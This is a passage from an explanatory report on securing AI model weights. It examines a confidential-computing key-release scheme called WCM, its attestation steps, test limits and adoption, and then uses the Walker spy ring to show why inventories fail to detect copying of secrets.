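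3. The customer starts the serving software in a protected part of the machine, and the software asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
4. The software creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it.
5. The processor signs an attestation that contains the challenge, the temporary public key and a measurement of the software. A measurement is a fingerprint of the software's state, much like a content hash. If the manifest requires it, the graphics processor (GPU) attests too.
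6. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
7. If everything matches, the broker locks the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. The software unlocks it and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The challenge stops a customer from reusing last month's valid attestation on a machine that has since changed. The temporary key protects against a machine presenting another's attestation as its own, because the machine presenting it would receive an encrypted key that it couldn't decrypt.

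The custodian has a great deal of power. If the customer's own staff run the broker, they control the key to weights they aren't supposed to read, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't cover. The builder could run the broker instead, but a machine on an isolated network couldn't reach it. An outside company could do the job if both sides trusted it, but attackers would then have reason to target it for the keys to every model it looked after.

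A measurement shows that the expected program is running, but not that the program is safe. Siddique points out that an approved application with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after attestation. The builder therefore has to review the serving software for ways the weights could leak, and review it again for each update, because any change to the measured software changes the measurement. A customer that installed an urgent security fix before the builder had approved it would lose access to the model at the next start.

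### Twenty-three files and three keys

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory supplies its finished model to a bank and runs the key broker itself. The bank uses the model on three servers, each with an encrypted file on its disk, and its nightly backups hold another 20. A copy register would need 23 entries, plus a new one every night, and the laboratory can't see any of these files. It can see every request for a key. The broker's log might look like this at noon on 2 December:

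| Request from | Software | Decision | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | Approved version | Key released | Renewed at 09:00 |
| Server 2 | Approved version | Key released | Missed its renewal at 09:05 |
| Server 3 | Changed version | Key refused | No key |
| A server the bank never mentioned | Approved version | Key released | Renewed at 10:30 |

Someone probably updated server 3 without telling the laboratory. The fourth server got a key because, in this example, the manifest specified the software and the type of chip but not the individual machines. It may be a spare, and the laboratory can ask the bank. The laboratory could not have discovered this server by searching its own disks.

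The log covers loaded copies, which the EU Code's registry leaves out. Software approves each loaded copy under rules that people agreed on beforehand. A signatory of the Code could perhaps offer such a log in place of the registry at customers' sites. In NVIDIA's design, the organisation that releases the keys is also responsible for auditing those releases.

WCM also requires the serving software to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop serving and wipe its key. The laboratory can therefore withdraw a model from a recipient, which Meta and Mistral could not do after their leaks. With daily renewal, a withdrawal takes effect after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. Hourly renewal would cut the average to 30 minutes, but any broker failure lasting more than an hour would then stop the model at every customer.

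The withdrawal depends on the software working correctly. The log doesn't show whether server 2 is switched off or still running with a key it failed to wipe. Siddique concedes that a change of state in OPAQUE's Python code can't by itself prove that a production machine has erased the key from memory.

The 23 files don't matter as long as the key stays secret, but a thief can take an encrypted backup today and wait. If the key gets out next year, every file locked with it becomes a usable copy, including those the bank has forgotten. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect files already stolen. The laboratory could limit the damage by using a different key for each customer, but it would still be sensible for the contract to require the bank to delete old backups.

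The key is also very small. At 256 bits, the strength the EU Code calls for, it takes up 32 bytes, while the weights take up 2 terabytes. The key fits on one line of paper, so RAND's limits on outgoing data would not stop it from leaving. Someone at the broker who can read the key and has an accomplice with an encrypted file doesn't need to move any weights. The register therefore has to record where the broker stores the key, who can read it, and which of the broker's backups contain it, as carefully as it once tracked the files.

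The laboratory still needs its ordinary register of internal copies, because WCM does not cover readable copies that researchers make before the model is encrypted.

### What the tests covered

OPAQUE released WCM as a developer preview, with a Python software kit and a public set of 91 tests. The specification has not reached version 1.0. The evidence that WCM works comes almost entirely from OPAQUE, which had a product to promote.

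All 91 tests pass. Their four levels, of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. The tests use synthetic attestations, with invented certificates in place of the chip makers' own, and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing therefore shows that the reference software makes the right decisions when it receives good or bad evidence, but not that a real chip would produce that evidence or keep the key hidden. Siddique calls the tests a "reference self-test, not independent certification".

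The public demonstration has the same limits. Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the kit, first with an approved measurement and then with a different one that represented modified serving software. The broker released the key for the first measurement and refused it for the second, which was not on the list. But the broker and the serving software ran in one ordinary program, the key was a placeholder, and no model was involved.

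OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 (a data centre GPU) and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. These runs are the better evidence, since real chips signed the attestations. But Pogorelec reports them as the company's own account, and a successful exchange shows only that a machine that hasn't been tampered with can get its key. It is little evidence of how well the system resists a customer who is trying to steal the weights.

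OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. If anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and get the same bytes, a reviewer can connect the fingerprint in a manifest to code that people have read. This result covers only the software kit, so the builder would have to make its own serving program reproducible too.

A builder that wants to rely on WCM has to test it on the machines it plans to use. Ideally, people with no stake in the result would also attack those machines.

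### When someone extracts the chip's key

The exchange depends on secrets inside the chips. A processor signs its attestation with a key that is never supposed to leave the hardware. An attacker who extracts that key can use a different computer to sign a statement that appears to come from the protected chip. Pogorelec calls this limit "sharp", because a valid signature looks the same whoever holds the key. The broker would send the model's key to the attacker's computer and log a normal release.

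Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips. OPAQUE refers to that research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. NVIDIA excludes both physical attacks and side channels (information leaked through a chip's behaviour, such as its timing) from what its design protects against.

Most uses of confidential computing can tolerate this risk. A cloud company's customers mainly worry about a curious administrator or a hacker, and the building has guards. Under WCM, the potential attacker is the customer, who owns the building and can keep the machine for years. The builder can refuse chips whose certificates the maker has revoked, but the maker revokes a certificate only after somebody has discovered the extraction. The log may contain a clue, for instance if a customer with three servers seems to have far more, but the builder shouldn't rely on it.

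How much this matters depends on the customer. WCM would probably have prevented the Miqu leak, because the customer's employee would have had an encrypted file and no key, and few employees could mount a physical attack on a processor. A foreign government with a well-equipped laboratory could, so the SL5 Task Force doesn't rely on chips alone. It also calls for guards, walls and data limits around them, which a builder can't provide at a customer's site.

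LLaMA is a harder case, because Meta's applicants wanted to examine the model's internals, retrain it and write their own tools. Software that only answered questions would have been of little use to them, but letting them run any code could have leaked the weights. WCM is better suited to customers who want to use a model than to those who want to study it.

### Who uses it

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it protects its weights with WCM. Anthropic has come closest, by taking over the company behind WCM. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported an acquisition in October, about a month after the specification came out. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, on a Japanese security site, describes the deal as Anthropic taking in the team while OPAQUE moves to close.

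That doesn't mean Anthropic will send Claude to customers in encrypted files. According to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), the aim is to make the work of AI agents more secure, which may have more to do with customers' data than with weights. Before the deal, Anthropic had published a white paper setting out principles for systems that use confidential computing to protect users' data, the model's weights or both.

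A developer could also adopt the method without adopting WCM. NVIDIA's design releases keys in much the same way, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with the company Tinfoil on unlocking a proprietary model only after attestation. WCM adds a common format for the conditions, so that a bank with models from four developers wouldn't need four incompatible brokers. Siddique argued in September that an open format needs independent implementations. With OPAQUE closing, WCM's future probably depends on whether anyone else writes an implementation.

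## The Walker spy ring: key lists photographed under an inventory system

Under a scheme like WCM, a thief who has an encrypted copy of the weights still needs the key. Similarly, during the Cold War, an enemy who captured a US military cipher machine still needed its daily settings to read messages. The services distributed these settings as key lists and key cards, which custodians numbered, signed for, counted and destroyed. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling copies of the lists to the Soviet Union around the start of 1968. The spy ring he built, which is the best-documented case of people copying inventoried secrets, lasted until 1985.

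### One day's settings on one list

US forces used the KW-7 more than any other cipher machine. The sender and the receiver had to set their machines the same way, and the settings changed every day. Anyone with a KW-7 and the right key list could read that day's messages on that network.

The services knew that the Soviets probably had a KW-7, because North Korea had captured the US spy ship Pueblo in January 1968 with a working one on board. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the services had always assumed that the Soviets couldn't read the messages without the key lists. That assumption was sound, but it meant that the secrecy of the messages depended entirely on the lists.

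A custodian on each ship or station signed for the lists, checked their serial numbers and recorded their destruction. After the arrests, the US defence secretary set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its 1985 report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, describes similar rules for Top Secret documents in general. They included receipts, serial numbers, inventories, records of who had seen each document, and a destruction certificate signed by two witnesses. Copying a document required its originator's permission. FAS's *The Bottom Line*, an undated training slide on key material, lists inventories every six months, monthly destruction reports and quarterly spot checks by the commanding officer. Walker's ships may have followed a different schedule.

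These rules were stricter in one respect than RAND's or the EU Code's rules for weights, because someone had to destroy each key list by a set date and sign a record of having done so.

### Copy first, then destroy

Walker could copy the key lists without stealing them, because the person responsible for an expired key had 72 hours to destroy it. He copied each key before destroying it. Crypto Museum's *John Walker* says the Soviets gave him a Minox C, a miniature camera, for photographing documents and key material. Every few months he left a batch of copies at an agreed spot for a Soviet agent to collect. The Soviets paid him more than a million dollars in total.

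Expired keys were still valuable because the Soviets could use them to decrypt messages they had recorded earlier. Estimates of how much they read vary widely. The Soviet defector Vitaly Yurchenko claimed that thousands of people had worked on the material and decrypted over a million messages. In 1994 a Russian source who claimed to have run the work said it had employed only 25 people and that their daily output was low.

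Suppose a ship received 60 daily lists and destroyed 31 of them in the first month. The inventory would show 29 remaining, and an inspector who opened the safe would find 29. If Walker had photographed all 31 before destroying them, the inspector would still find 29, and every destruction record would still be accurate.

Nuclear plants also keep accounts, but theirs can reveal a theft because a thief has to remove material. The operator adds arrivals to the opening stock, subtracts departures, and compares the result with a measurement of what is there. If the expected stock is 500 kilograms of plutonium and the measured stock is 492, the eight-kilogram difference is "material unaccounted for". Measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes, so a small theft can go undetected. Copying a key list or a model's weights removes nothing, so even a perfect measurement would find no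 shortfall.

In a 2005 master's thesis, Major Laura Heath of the US Army examined the Navy's system for broadcasting orders to ships at sea. In the abstract, which Schneier (2009) reproduces in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, Heath concludes that the auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". Heath also blames superficial background checks, the number of people with access, and the division of responsibility among many organisations.

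Heath's conclusion is about auditing as a method, so it holds even if some counts on Walker's ships did not balance. Some may have been wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a mislaid page or a clerical error, but no count led anyone to Walker.

Poor enforcement is a weaker explanation for Walker's success. The Pentagon commission found that many parts of the Defense Department ignored the rules on witnessing destruction, but two people who watch a list burn can't tell whether somebody photographed it the night before. Witnesses would have stopped Walker only if one of them had stayed with the list until it was destroyed.

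Accounting at least made spying more laborious. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, sold documents to Israel in 1984 and 1985, carrying them out of the office three times a week. His handlers copied only the documents he had to account for, so that he could return the originals.

When Walker photographed key lists, he left no record comparable to the computer records of the documents Pollard obtained. Pollard's commanding officer became suspicious on learning that he had searched computer files unrelated to his job. A colleague then reported that he had apparently left the building with classified papers. Computer records showed that he had obtained a huge number of documents, and a search of his workspace found none of them.

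### A tip from his former wife

In November 1984 Barbara Walker told the FBI that her former husband was a spy. The FBI did nothing at first, partly because she was an alcoholic, but agents in Norfolk, Virginia, took her more seriously. They asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for securing military ciphers, to look at her former husband's Navy file. NSA concluded that if he was a spy, the country had a big problem, because he had had access to a huge number of cipher keys.

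The FBI tapped Walker's phones. On 19 May 1985 agents followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of classified documents, and they arrested him at his motel early the next morning. In a passage of the thesis that a reader posted on Schneier's blog (2005), Heath says the FBI caught the ring only because Barbara Walker, angry over unpaid hush money, turned Walker in.

Marcus (1986) reports in *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open* that Walker's daughter Laura, whom he had tried to recruit, also talked to the FBI. The two women told agents about a man called "Jerry Wentworth". He was Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman and friend of Walker's who had agreed to join him in 1974 and kept supplying keys after Walker left the Navy in 1976. The indictment accused Whitworth of passing on secrets from three ships and a communications centre in California. If each kept its own accounts,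 inventory checks at all four failed to expose him. The court sentenced him to 365 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*.

Whitworth may have come close to exposing the ring himself. Marcus reports that the FBI received letters from someone who signed as "RUS" and offered to reveal a significant espionage system. Prosecutors believed Whitworth wrote them, though the judge ruled against using them as evidence.

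Earlier warnings had also come from outside the inventories. NSA learned that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had set up a department in the late 1960s to recruit foreign code clerks. Before the agency knew about Walker, a high-level NSA study concluded that keys were highly vulnerable. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, 20 years of military "failures" should have alerted the services. That is easier to say in hindsight, since a failed operation can have many causes.

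The accounts were also little help in establishing the damage, because they could show which keys Walker had handled but not which ones he had copied. Investigators relied partly on Walker for that information, and he repeatedly denied supplying keys for voice radios used in Vietnam before admitting it. As Whitworth's trial was ending in 1986, *Spy Ring the Untold Story of the Walker Case* reported that federal agents still saw a strong possibility that Walker had recruited other spies.

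### What the military changed

The Pentagon commission made 63 recommendations, without linking any of them to Walker because trials were still pending. Several dealt with the opportunity to copy:

- **Access to ciphers.** The Defense Department should restore special controls on people who handle cipher material. It had dropped them in 1975, when they covered hundreds of thousands of people and the benefits seemed too small to justify the paperwork.
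- **Copying machines.** Departments should control the machines that copy classified documents, for example by requiring two people to be present. Researchers should look for ways to build controls into the machines.
- **Working alone.** As a general policy, nobody should work alone where Top Secret material is in use or in storage.

Controls on copying machines wouldn't have stopped a man with his own camera, but the rule against working alone might have. The commission also wanted better accounts for documents at the lower classification of Secret, so it saw some value in counting, which can reveal lost or taken documents.

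In 1988 the authorities decided to emphasise two-person control of cipher keys, under which nobody handles a key alone. RAND's requirement that several people approve each new copy of a model's weights rests on similar reasoning. Two-person control would have made Walker's spying much harder, because to copy keys on a ship he would have needed an accomplice on that ship with access to the same material. It would not have made his spying impossible, since he recruited a friend, his brother and his son.

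NSA also sped up the move to electronic keying, which loads keys into cipher machines electronically. This can remove the paper key list that a clerk could photograph, but it shifts the risk to the equipment that makes and stores the keys, and to the people who run it.

The Navy, meanwhile, divided its communications into more networks than the two basic ones it had used for the Atlantic and the Pacific. A stolen key would then open a smaller share of the traffic. Encrypting a model's weights with a separate key for each customer would similarly limit the damage from a leaked key.

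### A photograph and a 2-terabyte file

Weights are far harder to carry off than a key list, which fits in one photograph. If a photographed page holds perhaps 3,000 characters, then even at one byte per character the hypothetical laboratory's 2-terabyte model would fill almost 670 million pages. Photographing one page a second would take 21 years. A thief therefore has to copy the files through computers, which can log the transfer, or carry off a drive that holds them. Limits on the rate of outgoing data also hinder the theft of a 2-terabyte file, but they would have been useless against Walker's film.

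But somebody has to keep the logs and read them. A National Academies text on insider threats notes that audit logs can hold too much data to easily find what matters, and that keeping large volumes of them for a long time is expensive, though secure logs can still serve as evidence afterwards. Walker had been spying for about 17 years when the FBI arrested him, so 90 days of logs would have covered very little of his spying.

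The size of the weights no longer protects them if the thief already has an encrypted copy and needs only its 32-byte key. The Navy was in a very similar position after North Korea captured the Pueblo. A developer that encrypts its weights should therefore require two people for any operation that could export the key.

In another respect, weights are more exposed than key lists were. Each list opened only one day's messages on one network, so Walker and Whitworth had to keep copying. If they had copied lists once a month for 15 years with a 1% chance of discovery each time, the chance of someone catching them in the act at least once would have been about 84%. Nobody caught them copying, which suggests the risk each time was below 1%. Someone who steals a finished model needs to succeed only once, so a control with a 1% chance of detecting a theft gives almost no protection.

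Walker was also one of the people responsible for the lists he copied. In the laboratory's register, the head of research computing is the custodian of the research copy, W-0003. Someone other than the custodian should review the logs of who read the files as well as count the copies, because a commanding officer's spot check would have found nothing wrong in Walker's safe.

Walker copied key lists just before destroying them, so the time just before deletion needs particular attention. He had to handle an expired list to destroy it, but a file of weights can be deleted without being read. Once W-0003 expires on 31 January 2027, the laboratory could therefore block all access except by the program that computes hashes, and raise an alarm on any other attempt to read the file.
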